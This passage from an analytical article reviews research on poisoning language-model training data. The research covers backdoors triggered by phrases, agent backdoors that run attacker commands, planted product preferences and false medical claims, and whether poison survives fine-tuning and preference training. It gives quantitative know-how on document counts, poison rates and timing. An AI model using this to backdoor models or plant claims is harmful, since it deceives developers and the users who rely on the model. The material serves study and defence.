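The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The poison rate is that total divided by the number of tokens in the training set.

| Model | Training tokens | Poison rate with 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
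| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The smallest model's poison rate was about 22 times the largest model's, yet the smallest model learned the backdoor last and most weakly. If the poison rate had determined the outcome, the order should have been reversed.

The larger models trained on more clean text, which might weaken a backdoor, but they also had more parameters, which might help them learn from fewer examples. These two effects could have cancelled out, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that clean data has no effect on the attack.

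The runs with half and double the usual data help separate the effect of the share of poison from that of model size. From the smallest of these training sets to the largest, the share falls fourfold while the model stays the same size. The backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents, roughly 150 to 250 for the 600-million-parameter model and 100 to 200 for the 2-billion-parameter one. A fourfold range is fairly narrow, though, and the researchers did not repeat this test on the two larger models.

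### A second behaviour

Gibberish is an unusual behaviour to teach, because the model only has to stop making sense. Souly and colleagues therefore also taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. To save computing time, they resumed training from a published intermediate version of Pythia 6.9B, an open model, saved halfway through its original pretraining. They varied the poison rate between 0.1 and 5 per cent and counted how often the model switched languages.

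The backdoor's success rate was similar across runs that had trained on the same number of poisoned samples, even though those with a lower poison rate had also trained on much more clean text. The model rarely switched languages without the trigger, and similar phrases usually had no effect.

The amount of clean text the model had trained on beforehand made little difference either. The researchers took versions of Pythia from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps into training and trained each on the same poisoned batches with the same step size. All three learned the switch to German after about four batches.

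The number of poisoned samples does not explain every result. When the researchers packed more poisoned samples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total. They hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data as well as a certain number of poisoned samples. This is plausible because each step updates the parameters only once. Fifty similar samples in one batch push the model in the same direction in a single update, whereas if they are spread over fifty batches, each sample can correct what the previous ones left unlearned.

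The number of steps cannot be the whole explanation, because the test on the three versions of Pythia needed only about four steps. But the batches in those steps consisted entirely of poisoned text, about 4,100 samples in total. Poisoned documents are unlikely to be so concentrated in a web campaign. If 250 documents are scattered through 260 billion tokens, they are on average about a billion tokens apart.

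### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is much cheaper than pretraining, so researchers can vary the amount of clean data over a wider range. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They increased the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and found that the number of poisoned ones still largely determined success. They summarised the results with a fitted equation:

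success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80 per cent, the equation gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. That is why the paper's title has "near-constant" rather than "constant". The researchers warn that many other equations would fit the same results, so this one is a poor guide outside the range they tested.

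The number of poisoned examples needed depends on how the developer trains the model. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80 per cent success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. With 1,000 examples, changing only the step size varied the number needed between 20 and 90. A developer may therefore be able to make an attack harder by training with smaller steps, without adding clean data.

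Later work on fine-tuning found similar results over smaller ranges of dataset size. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack that uses poisoned examples to make a model reveal its other training data. With 100 poisoned examples, the attack stayed about equally effective when the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000.

*PoisonForge* (2026) covers 12 models with between 2 and 32 billion parameters. Ten poisoned examples, 1 per cent of the fine-tuning set, produced the unwanted behaviour in 38.8 per cent of tests on average. This rate had no consistent relation to model size, which suggests that a larger model isn't automatically safer. The comparison cannot show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the set matters, because the share was the same for every model.

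### What the 250 counts

The 250 refers to documents the model trained on. Souly and colleagues put them directly into the training data, so the documents did not have to be found by a crawler, pass filters, or be selected in sampling. A campaign on the open web would have to plant many more, given the inclusion probability that Graf and colleagues measured. The documents Souly and colleagues used might have done especially badly there, because quality filters tend to catch long stretches of random tokens.

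Anthropic similarly argues that attackers gain less than it might seem from learning that they need fewer documents, because they were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting text they control into a training set.

The size of each document matters too. The comments in the test by Graf and colleagues averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. If 250 of them reached a run, they would add roughly 12,500 tokens of planted text, about 3 per cent of the 420,000 in the backdoor experiment. Souly and colleagues varied the number of documents but not their typical length, so we don't know whether 250 short comments would work as well as 250 long documents.

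We also can't simply count exposures instead of documents. A run that draws 50 poisoned documents five times each has 250 exposures, but the model sees only 50 different texts. In the pretraining experiments, each poisoned document had its own random gibberish, and the trigger was the main thing the documents had in common. A model that sees the same 50 texts repeatedly might memorize them instead of learning the general response to the trigger.

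### Larger models and longer training

The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, and no model was trained on more than about 40 tokens per parameter. Many developers now train for much longer, since a smaller model with more training costs less to run. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter, and the 7-billion-parameter one on about 850.

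In a run of 5.5 trillion tokens, 250 poisoned documents of the same length would make up 0.0000076 per cent of the data, about a twentieth of the lowest share at which the attack worked for Souly and colleagues. The average gap between consecutive poisoned documents would grow from one billion tokens to 22 billion, and a model can forget part of what it learned from one before training reaches the next.

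The experiments give that extrapolation some support. They covered a 43-fold range in total training data, from 6 to 260 billion tokens, and Olmo 3 was trained on 21 times the upper figure. But most of that range came from increasing model size and training data together. For a single model size, the pretraining runs varied the amount of data only by a factor of four, whereas going from 20 to 850 tokens per parameter increases a 7-billion-parameter model's training data more than 40-fold.

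Backdooring a larger model may take fewer poisoned documents because the model learns more from each exposure, but longer training may raise the number. Nobody appears to have published a pretraining experiment that measures the net effect at the scale of current commercial models. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend holds.

### Harder behaviours

A backdoor that makes a model perform an action is probably harder to plant than one that makes it produce gibberish. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with agents, which are models that can run commands on a computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then gave each model ordinary post-training. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent run a command the attacker chose.

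The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each of about 1,000 prompts, and counted a prompt as a success for the attacker if the command appeared in at least one attempt. The table shows the results for one of their two triggers.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.0% | not tested | 20.8% |
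| 4 billion | 100 billion | not tested | 1.4% | 0.8% |

With the other trigger, 250 documents also produced no successes at any of the three sizes. So 250 documents are not always enough to plant a backdoor, and for some behaviours even 50,000 may achieve little.

This doesn't refute Souly and colleagues, because the experiments differ in too many ways. The poisoned documents were much shorter. The poison rates that Hu and colleagues give imply an average of about 200 tokens, so 250 documents contained only an eighth as much poisoned text as the gibberish experiment used. The researchers also measured success after post-training, so a score of zero could mean that the model never learned the backdoor, or that it learned it and later lost it.

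The results don't show whether count or share matters for this behaviour either. The last column seems to support share, since the same 50,000 documents worked much better among 40 billion tokens than among 100 billion. But the 4-billion model did slightly better with 2,500 documents than with 50,000, which fits neither explanation. Each figure comes from a single run, and results vary a great deal between runs. When Hu and colleagues trained the 4-billion model three times with a poison rate of 0.1 per cent, the same trigger worked on 3.8 to 20.0 per cent of prompts, depending on the run.

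The paper's main experiments give clearer evidence about model size. All three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same 0.1 per cent of poison, roughly 500,000 documents. With the more effective trigger, the attack's average success rate rose from 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent at 4 billion. This supports the idea that a larger model size can make up for some dilution.

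### Why clean text may not dilute a backdoor

Part of the explanation is probably that clean text rarely contains the trigger. A page about beekeeping, for example, doesn't teach the model what should follow a phrase that isn't on the page, so it provides little training signal to unlearn the response to the trigger.

Clean examples can even strengthen a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers generated by a second copy instructed to answer only in German. Each request for a list included the same user name as a trigger. The fine-tuned model never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists, from a copy without those instructions and with no name in the requests, the model answered in German 72 per cent of the time if the question contained the name, and never if it didn't.

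They explain this with a simple regression. Suppose the model attributes German partly to the task of continuing a list and partly to the name:

tendency towards German = a · task + b · name

The poisoned examples always contain both the task and the name, so they determine only the sum a + b. The model can attribute German mostly to the task, in which case the poisoning has no effect when someone asks an ordinary question. The clean examples contain the task without the name and don't favour German, so they push a towards zero and leave b to account for the effect.

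The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. In another experiment, 600 poisoned examples mixed with 20,000 clean ones produced the unwanted behaviour in 77.3 per cent of responses, while 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of the same total size produced it in only 7.7 per cent. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones. Unrelated text weakened it, and most of a pretraining corpus is unrelated to any given poison. So the experiments show that dilution can fail or backfire in fine-tuning, but they don't establish how much clean web text helps or hurts a backdoor in pretraining.

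*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives how strong a trigger must be to succeed at a given poison rate π, using a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. If the neuron can only weigh fixed features of the data, the required strength scales as π^(−1/2), so cutting the poison rate to a hundredth of its value requires a trigger ten times as strong. If the neuron can learn a new feature that detects the trigger, the required strength scales as π^(−1/4), and the same cut requires a trigger only about three times as strong.

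Seddik and Seddik describe this as consistent with the near-constant count, but it explains the count only in part. In their model, a lower share of poison still makes the attack harder. That share fell by a factor of 22 between the 600-million-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models, so by their formula the trigger would need to be about 2.2 times as strong. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout and saw no loss of effectiveness. Seddik and Seddik confirmed their formula on artificial data and small images, and it may not carry over to language models.

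### Damage without a trigger

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of AI security, restates the result as a general rule that poisoning depends on the number of poisoned samples, not their share of the training data. It adds that the 2025 International AI Safety Report highlighted the finding as a challenge to the idea that larger datasets dilute the risk. The experiments support the rule only for backdoors with simple behaviours.

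For an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything, the share does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained small models on data with different poison rates and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C · ε^a

Here ε is the poison rate, and C and a are fitted constants that varied with model size and training length. If a were 1, doubling the clean data while keeping the amount of poison fixed would roughly halve the damage. These experiments used higher poison rates than most work on backdoors because the researchers were looking for a general decline in quality. On ordinary text, every clean page helps correct the errors that the poison introduces, so a few hundred poisoned documents could not noticeably reduce the general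 quality of a model trained on trillions of tokens.

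## How much repetition does a planted claim need?

Clean text does little to weaken a backdoor, because it rarely contains the trigger. But a planted claim usually concerns something people already write about. If a campaign publishes pages saying that one make of car breaks down less than another, the training run will also contain reviews, forum posts and repair stories about both makes, and many of them will contradict the claim. A claim may therefore need more poisoned documents than a backdoor. The number needed may also grow with the training set, because a bigger crawl brings in more ordinary text about cars.

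This explanation is plausible but needs testing. To see what it predicts, suppose that a model simply reproduces the proportions in its training data. If n planted passages and m contrary passages answer the same question, the model gives the planted answer with probability

p = n / (n + m)

With 250 planted passages and 1,000 contrary ones (m), p is 20 per cent. If the developer doubles the training data and the campaign adds nothing, m rises to 2,000 and p falls to 11 per cent. A secret trigger has no contrary passages, so p stays at 100 per cent however much clean text the developer adds, provided the model has learned the pattern.

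### Training on text that disagrees

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some runs the errors were random. In others, Krestnikov applied the same false rule to every problem of the same type. He then measured the correct solution's share of the total probability that the model gave to it and to every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. A model that only copied the proportions in its data would give the correct solution a 50 per cent share.

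In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 59.0 per cent when the errors were random and 48.8 per cent when they followed a consistent false rule. With the false rule, the share was slightly lower in smaller models. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50 per cent to the wrong solutions being a little shorter, since shorter texts tend to get more probability. So these models gave about the same weight to a truth and an equally common, consistent falsehood. A campaign that repeats one claim is much more like the consistent rule than like random errors.

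Another false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in each problem, was an exception. Under this rule, the correct solution had 55.6 per cent in the 86-million-parameter model. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for the difference.

Web passages also differ in style, so they may not all count equally in the formula. *Formality is Favored* (2024) describes models trained on invented biographies that gave conflicting details about the same person. According to Krestnikov's summary, the models followed the details from text with greater formality and surface quality.

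A more direct test would keep the number of planted passages fixed and vary how many passages contradict them. Biographies like those in *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) would suit this test because they come in pairs that describe the same person and differ in only one detail.

### Tipping a preference between two companies

Graf and colleagues tested planted claims by pretraining models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text from Olmo 3's data, at about 40 tokens per parameter. In poisoned runs, the training data also included short questions and answers that favoured one of two competitors. The pairs were Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, the researchers wrote 60 texts by hand, giving various reasons for the preference, such as safety or cost. They trained on 40 of these and kept 20 for testing.

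The test compared the probability of an answer that favoured the promoted company with the probability of the same answer with the names swapped. A score of 50 per cent means no overall preference, and 100 per cent means that the model always favours the promoted company. Models trained without poison scored between 52.1 and 55.3 per cent.

At a poison rate of 0.001 per cent, the score rose by 3.0 points in the smallest model and by 11.2 in the largest. The larger models also trained on more text, so the same rate gave them more poison, and the difference does not by itself show that they are easier to influence. The table sorts all 15 runs by the approximate amount of poison, which is the rate Graf and colleagues report multiplied by the length of the run.

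| Poison tokens (calculated) | Model | Poison rate | Rise in score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 |
| 60,000 | 150 million | 0.001% | 4.7 |
| 104,000 | 260 million | 0.001% | 6.5 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | 16.0 |
| 1.04 million | 260 million | 0.01% | 15.1 |
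| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 |
| 2.84 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 18.7 |
| 6 million | 150 million | 0.1% | 20.1 |
| 10.4 million | 260 million | 0.1% | 19.6 |
| 28.4 million | 709 million | 0.1% | 20.7 |
| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 |

The rise in score follows the number of poisoned tokens fairly closely. The 65-million-parameter model with 0.01 per cent poison and the 709-million-parameter model with 0.001 per cent trained on similar numbers of poisoned tokens, about 260,000 and 284,000. Their scores rose by 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the poison rates differed by a factor of ten.

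The result is less clear for two models whose poison counts match less closely. The 150-million-parameter model trained on about 600,000 poison tokens and its score rose by 16.0 points, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 520,000 and its score rose by 11.2. The 15 per cent difference in poison tokens hardly seems enough to explain this gap. Dilution may have weakened the effect in the larger model, which trained on nearly nine times as much text in total, but the gap could also be due to chance.

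Three pairs of companies are too few to interpret the gap between these two runs. Graf and colleagues report only the average over the pairs, and if the score for one pair had risen by 15 points more, the average would have risen by 5 more, which is larger than the gap. The experiment supports the conclusion that planted text changed these preferences and that more of it generally changed them more, but it cannot support fine comparisons between individual runs.

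The experiment also doesn't show how hard it would be to plant a claim that nearly everyone disputes. The clean models had almost no preference between the companies, so the poison had little to overcome. Making a model name the wrong capital of France would probably take more poison.

The experiment also repeated its texts many times. At roughly 50 tokens per text, 26,000 tokens come to about 520 exposures, or 13 for each of the 40 texts. At the high end, 52 million tokens come to about a million exposures, or 26,000 for each text. The counts per text are uncertain because an appendix mentions only 20 variants for each pair of companies, too few to supply both the training and the test texts.

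Beyond a few million tokens, extra poison made almost no difference, and the scores levelled off between about 71 and 74 per cent. By the simple formula, the preference should approach 100 per cent once planted comparisons far outnumber natural ones, as a million of them presumably would. The models may have memorised the 40 texts without becoming much more likely to favour the company in new sentences.

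The planted texts in these runs looked like chat transcripts, which a filter could easily recognise. When the researchers used plainer question-and-answer labels or removed the labels, the scores still rose by 17.4 to 19.6 points at the highest poison rate. All these figures are for pretrained models, and fine-tuning reduced the effect.

### False medical claims

Most medical text in a training set presumably contradicts a false medical claim. Alber and colleagues tested this case in a paper published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They simulated an attack on the Pile, an older public training dataset, and targeted three medical fields, including general medicine and neurosurgery, according to TechSpot.

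The researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with misinformation for the attack on vaccines, a poison rate of 0.001 per cent. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* gives the result as a 4.8 per cent increase in harmful content from 2,000 articles, or about 500 tokens each. The researchers had generated 150,000 such articles with AI in a day.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes the measure as harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts, which are chosen to bring out bad answers. Neither account gives the rate before poisoning, so the 4.8 per cent could be an increase in percentage points or a relative one. If the rate started at 20 per cent, for example, a percentage-point increase would bring it to 24.8 per cent and a relative increase to about 21 per cent.

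NYU Langone, the team's own institution, reports that standard benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. Its summary also lists GPT-4 among the poisoned models, but outsiders cannot add documents to GPT-4's training data, so the researchers presumably trained the poisoned models themselves.

The researchers also built a program that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful answers, and 81.3 per cent of the answers it flagged were harmful. Such a check can find harmful answers even when no one knows which training documents caused them.

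So a small share of poison can have an effect even on a subject with a large and mostly reliable literature. But 2,000 articles is eight times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor, and we can't tell from this result whether 250 would have been enough, or whether the same 2,000 would have worked as well in a trillion tokens. We also can't compare 4.8 per cent directly with 11.2 points, because Alber and colleagues measured harmful answers in general, while Graf and colleagues measured the probability of one particular preference.

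### How a model keeps or loses a fact

A claim can fail even if no other text contradicts it, because the model may forget it between exposures. In their experiments with invented facts, Chang and colleagues measured how much of the gain from training on a fact remained after t further steps:

R(t) = (ℓ(t) − ℓ_before) / (ℓ_peak − ℓ_before)

Here ℓ is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right ending of a test sentence. If ℓ rises from −10 to −6 after training on the fact and later falls to −9, a quarter of the gain remains.

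Forgetting followed a power law in the number of training steps, fast at first and then slower. Larger batches slowed it. If R reaches zero before the next exposure, the effects of the exposures don't accumulate. Chang and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why models know so little about rarely mentioned subjects. By the same reasoning, a longer run with no extra copies of a claim would weaken the claim's effect, because the gaps between exposures grow.

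Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on invented biographies to estimate how much information a model can store in total. With 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, which seems to be close to their limit. With 100 exposures, they stored about half as much.

The biographies filled the models' whole capacity, and a single claim takes up very little of it, so 1,000 exposures should not be taken as the dose for one claim. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

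Their experiments with junk data are more relevant to a web crawl. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored about a twentieth of the useful knowledge they stored without junk. With 300 exposures they stored about a third of that amount, and with 1,000 about three quarters. The junk was low-value text that didn't contradict the useful facts, so unrelated text can also interfere with learning.

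Adding a special marker to the start of every useful passage, much as a developer might add a website's name, raised the amount the models stored from a twentieth to about half of what they stored without junk. Developers could label trusted sources this way, but the experiment did not test whether that would make planted claims from other sources harder to learn.

### A threshold that more training does not cross

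Models can fail to learn a fact even after thousands of exposures. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed 320,000 invented biographies into ordinary web text and tested whether models could reproduce details such as a person's birthplace. When biographies made up 25 per cent or less of the mix, models with 70 million parameters got almost nothing right. Accuracy began to improve steadily only above 30 per cent.

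Extending the run from 32 billion to 512 billion tokens did not help when biographies made up 20 per cent of the training data. Accuracy stayed near zero, even though each biography appeared about 3,000 times. A 410-million-parameter model also learned almost nothing from about 200 appearances of each of 1.28 million biographies at the same share, but it reached 80 per cent accuracy when the share was 40 per cent.

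The 30 per cent threshold covers 320,000 different people, so each person gets about one part in a million of the training text. Graf and colleagues changed a model of similar size with a much smaller total share, 0.001 per cent, but all of it planted a single preference. That preference got about eleven times as much of the training text as each person did. A campaign that divides its pages among many unrelated claims may teach a model none of them, even if its total share of the data is fairly large.

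Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by the model's limited capacity. Training tends to use that capacity for whatever reduces the average loss most. A detail about one person reduces the loss only when that person comes up, which happens much less often than a common phrase does. The detail becomes worth storing only if it appears often enough, or if the model is large enough to have already learned most of what is more useful.

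This can be put roughly in a formula. Suppose the loss on web text falls with model size M in proportion to M^(−α). Each extra unit of capacity then reduces the loss by an amount proportional to M^(−(1+α)). A fact with share f of the training text is worth storing if it reduces the loss by more than that, so the critical share is

f* ∝ 1 / M^(1+α)

Gu and colleagues found such a power law between model size and the critical share in experiments, both for invented biographies and for facts from Wikipedia. The formula assumes the model has trained long enough to use its capacity well, and it does not account for forgetting.

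### The same texts in a larger corpus

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested dilution at a larger scale in *Hubble*. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They inserted the same passages from books, biographies and test questions into both datasets, with a random number of copies of each, from 0 to 256. The inserted texts made up 0.08 per cent of the smaller dataset and 0.016 per cent of the larger one.

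For the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised nearly every kind of text less well after training on 500 billion tokens than after 100 billion. The researchers conclude that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the dataset. The larger model needed fewer copies than the smaller one, as expected from the capacity argument.

After only 16 copies of a biography in the smaller dataset, the 8-billion-parameter model could supply missing details with nearly 100 per cent accuracy when the prompt contained most of the rest. The inserted texts averaged about 100 tokens, so 16 copies made up about 1,600 of the dataset's 100 billion tokens. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt contained only the person's name. The name-only test is closer to the conditions for a planted claim, which has to come up in answer to questions its author did not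 write.

At high copy numbers, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on differently worded versions of each biography did better on that harder test, when given only the name, than one trained on exact copies.

The timing of the copies also mattered. At the end of training, the 1-billion-parameter model showed no measurable memorization of texts that had appeared only in the first quarter. It memorized texts more strongly when they were concentrated in the last quarter than when they were spread over the whole run. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend that developers place sensitive data early in training. Developers could do the same with web pages that anyone can edit, without identifying the poisoned ones.

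### Does the count matter, or the share?

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed for a simple backdoor barely changed with the size of the training set, while Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies had less effect in a larger training set. Part of the disagreement is explained by the fact that the experiments did not all vary the same things.

| Comparison | What the researchers changed | Result |
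|---|---|---|
| Backdoors, main runs (Souly and colleagues) | Model size and data together | Similar number of documents needed |
| Company preferences (Graf and colleagues) | Model size and data together | Similar amounts of poison had similar or weaker effects in larger models |
| Backdoors, extra runs (Souly and colleagues) | Data only, fourfold | Similar number of documents needed |
| Inserted texts (Wei and colleagues) | Data only, fivefold | Same number of copies had less effect |

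The number of exposures needed is the critical share multiplied by the number of training tokens, D. Using the capacity formula,

exposures needed ∝ D / M^(1+α)

If a developer trains every model on 20 tokens per parameter, the amount of training data D grows in proportion to model size M, and the number of exposures needed is proportional to M^(−α). With an illustrative α of 0.3, a model 22 times as large would need about 40 per cent as many exposures. The count would therefore change much less than the amount of data, which grows 22-fold, even though the fact's share of the data determines whether the model learns it. If the developer instead trains the same model on five times as much text, it needs five times as many exposures.

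The near-constant count in the main backdoor runs and the results on company preferences are therefore both compatible with a threshold that depends on share. But the formula describes facts in fully trained models, so it may not apply to backdoors.

It also does not explain why the number of documents needed did not grow with the amount of data when Souly and colleagues changed nothing else. On this point, the results for backdoors and inserted texts do seem to differ.

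Contrary text cannot be the whole reason. Many of the inserted biographies described invented people, so nothing else in the corpus contradicted them, but dilution weakened those too. The difference between the biographies and the backdoors may lie in what the models had to learn. All the backdoor documents taught one response to one trigger, while a biography contains many separate details, written in the same ordinary phrases as millions of other pages. Training on those pages could gradually overwrite the details without contradicting any of them. A planted claim about a real company or medicine uses ordinary phrases too, and other pages may also contradict it.

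A better test would train one model size on increasing amounts of clean text while keeping three kinds of poison fixed: a backdoor, a claim about an invented subject and a claim about a disputed real one. If contrary text helps weaken a planted claim, the disputed claim should weaken fastest. If ordinary text is enough to overwrite a claim, both claims should weaken at about the same rate while the backdoor persists. Until someone runs such a test, 250 documents is a poor estimate of how many a planted claim needs, especially in a model that trains on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

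## Does the effect last until the model is released?

A backdoor or claim that a model learns in pretraining can fade before release, either later in pretraining or during midtraining, fine-tuning or preference training.

### More training on clean text

The stretch of clean pretraining after the last exposure is usually short. If n exposures fall at random points in a run, the average share of the run that remains after the last one is

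remaining share = 1 / (n + 1)

With 250 exposures, this is about 0.4 per cent of a run of 5.5 trillion tokens, or 22 billion tokens. With 17 exposures, it is about 5.6 per cent, or 306 billion tokens, so forgetting also weakens a small campaign more.

Souly and colleagues measured how a backdoor decays in their experiment with the half-trained Pythia 6.9B. Once the trigger almost always made the model switch to German, they continued training it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the trigger's success rate slowly fell.

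They did this with three ways of mixing poisoned samples into the batches. Each had produced a nearly perfect backdoor, but the backdoors weakened at different speeds. One weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. The researchers drew no general rule from three cases, and a single half-life could not describe the curves because they cross. The test was also short, since 1,700 steps are about 2 per cent of what remained of Pythia's original run.

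Models show the same kind of forgetting with ordinary text. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens and conducted ten experiments within that single training run. In one, they followed individual batches and saw the quick gain and partial loss that Chang and colleagues had measured for invented facts. In another, they scattered the answers to test questions through the data. Four copies raised the model's score on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19.

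Midtraining, the stage that trains on selected data, could weaken or strengthen the poison's effect. Its large early updates may overwrite what the model learned before, but if the selected data includes poisoned documents, each one carries more weight than it did in pretraining. Hu and colleagues, who tested backdoors in agents, describe midtraining's effect on poison as an open question.

The closest evidence comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which reports a test of whether texts about AI systems influence how a model behaves as an AI assistant. The study was not about attacks. The researchers pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For some models, about 1 per cent of the data was generated documents in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. The researchers then gave each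 model scenarios with a good and a bad option. Before post-training, a model without the added documents chose the bad option 45 per cent of the time. The figure was 51 per cent after training with the documents about bad behaviour and 9 per cent after training with those about good behaviour.

When the researchers added the documents only in midtraining or in a brief stage after it, the pretrained models changed more, although they had seen only about a tenth as much of the added text. The researchers could not explain why one model that had trained on the bad examples throughout seemed to behave better as midtraining went on, even though that stage contained more of them.

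### Fine-tuning and preference training

Fine-tuning is short compared with pretraining. Tice and colleagues, who closely followed Olmo 3's recipe, fine-tuned on about 4 billion tokens of example conversations, less than 1 per cent of the number used in pretraining. Like clean web text, these conversations rarely contain a backdoor's secret trigger, so they are more likely to weaken a planted claim than a backdoor.

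In a common method of preference training, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the training program minimises, for each pair of answers,

L = −log σ( β · [ log( p(better) / p_ref(better) ) − log( p(worse) / p_ref(worse) ) ] )

Here p is the probability the model gives an answer, and p_ref is the probability from a fixed copy made before this stage began. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the copy. The loss falls when the model favours the better answer more strongly than the copy does. If the copy contains a backdoor, the model starts preference training with the same backdoor, and the loss does not directly push the model to remove it unless some of the pairs relate to it.

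Post-training may also change a model less deeply than its answers suggest. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) summarises findings that safety training mainly alters the first few tokens of an answer, and that further fine-tuning tends to move a model back towards what it learned in pretraining. If the same is true of poisoned data, a planted pattern could remain in the parameters after it stops appearing in the model's answers.

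Two experiments suggest that how well preference training counters poisoning depends on what the preference pairs are about. In both, the poison was in the fine-tuning data, so neither tests pretraining. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters refused harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Preference training on clean pairs about harmlessness deactivated the backdoor. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), the attack targeted a 3-billion-parameter model's step-by-step reasoning. Preference training on 10,000 examples of correct and incorrect mathematics weakened the attack, but it still succeeded more than half the time. The harmlessness pairs may have worked better because they dealt directly with the behaviour that the backdoor unlocked, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

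### Four attacks and what remained of them

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024; a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who tested filters) was the first direct study of whether pretraining poison survives post-training. The researchers pretrained models with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens. Poisoned documents, placed at random positions, made up 0.1 per cent of the data, or 100 million tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on two public datasets, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and applied DPO on the same material.

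The researchers trained separate models for each of four aims and called an effect persistent if the poisoned model still differed measurably from a clean one after all this.

| Aim | Result after post-training |
|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Persisted, in up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating a private prompt after a trigger | Persisted |
| Answering harmful requests after a trigger | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
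| Favouring one product, or a false comparison, without a trigger | Persisted |

The researchers compared the second attack with a hand-written request that tries to make a clean model reveal its prompt. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, the backdoor revealed more than the request did. For the fourth attack, they planted 50 product preferences and 50 false factual comparisons, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Mount Everest. The models leaned towards the planted answers even on questions that had not appeared in training.

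The third attack failed, but when the trigger was present, the models often wrote incoherent text instead of refusing or giving a usable harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may not have been capable enough to learn such a complex pattern. The failure is therefore weak evidence that ordinary safety training would remove the same backdoor from a stronger model.

The researchers also repeated the gibberish attack, their most effective, at lower poison rates. A rate of 0.01 per cent worked about as well as 0.1 per cent, and the backdoor still clearly survived post-training at 0.001 per cent. That lowest rate is equivalent to a million poisoned tokens, somewhat more than twice the number in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. The researchers tested the other effects only at 0.1 per cent, so those might not last at such low rates.

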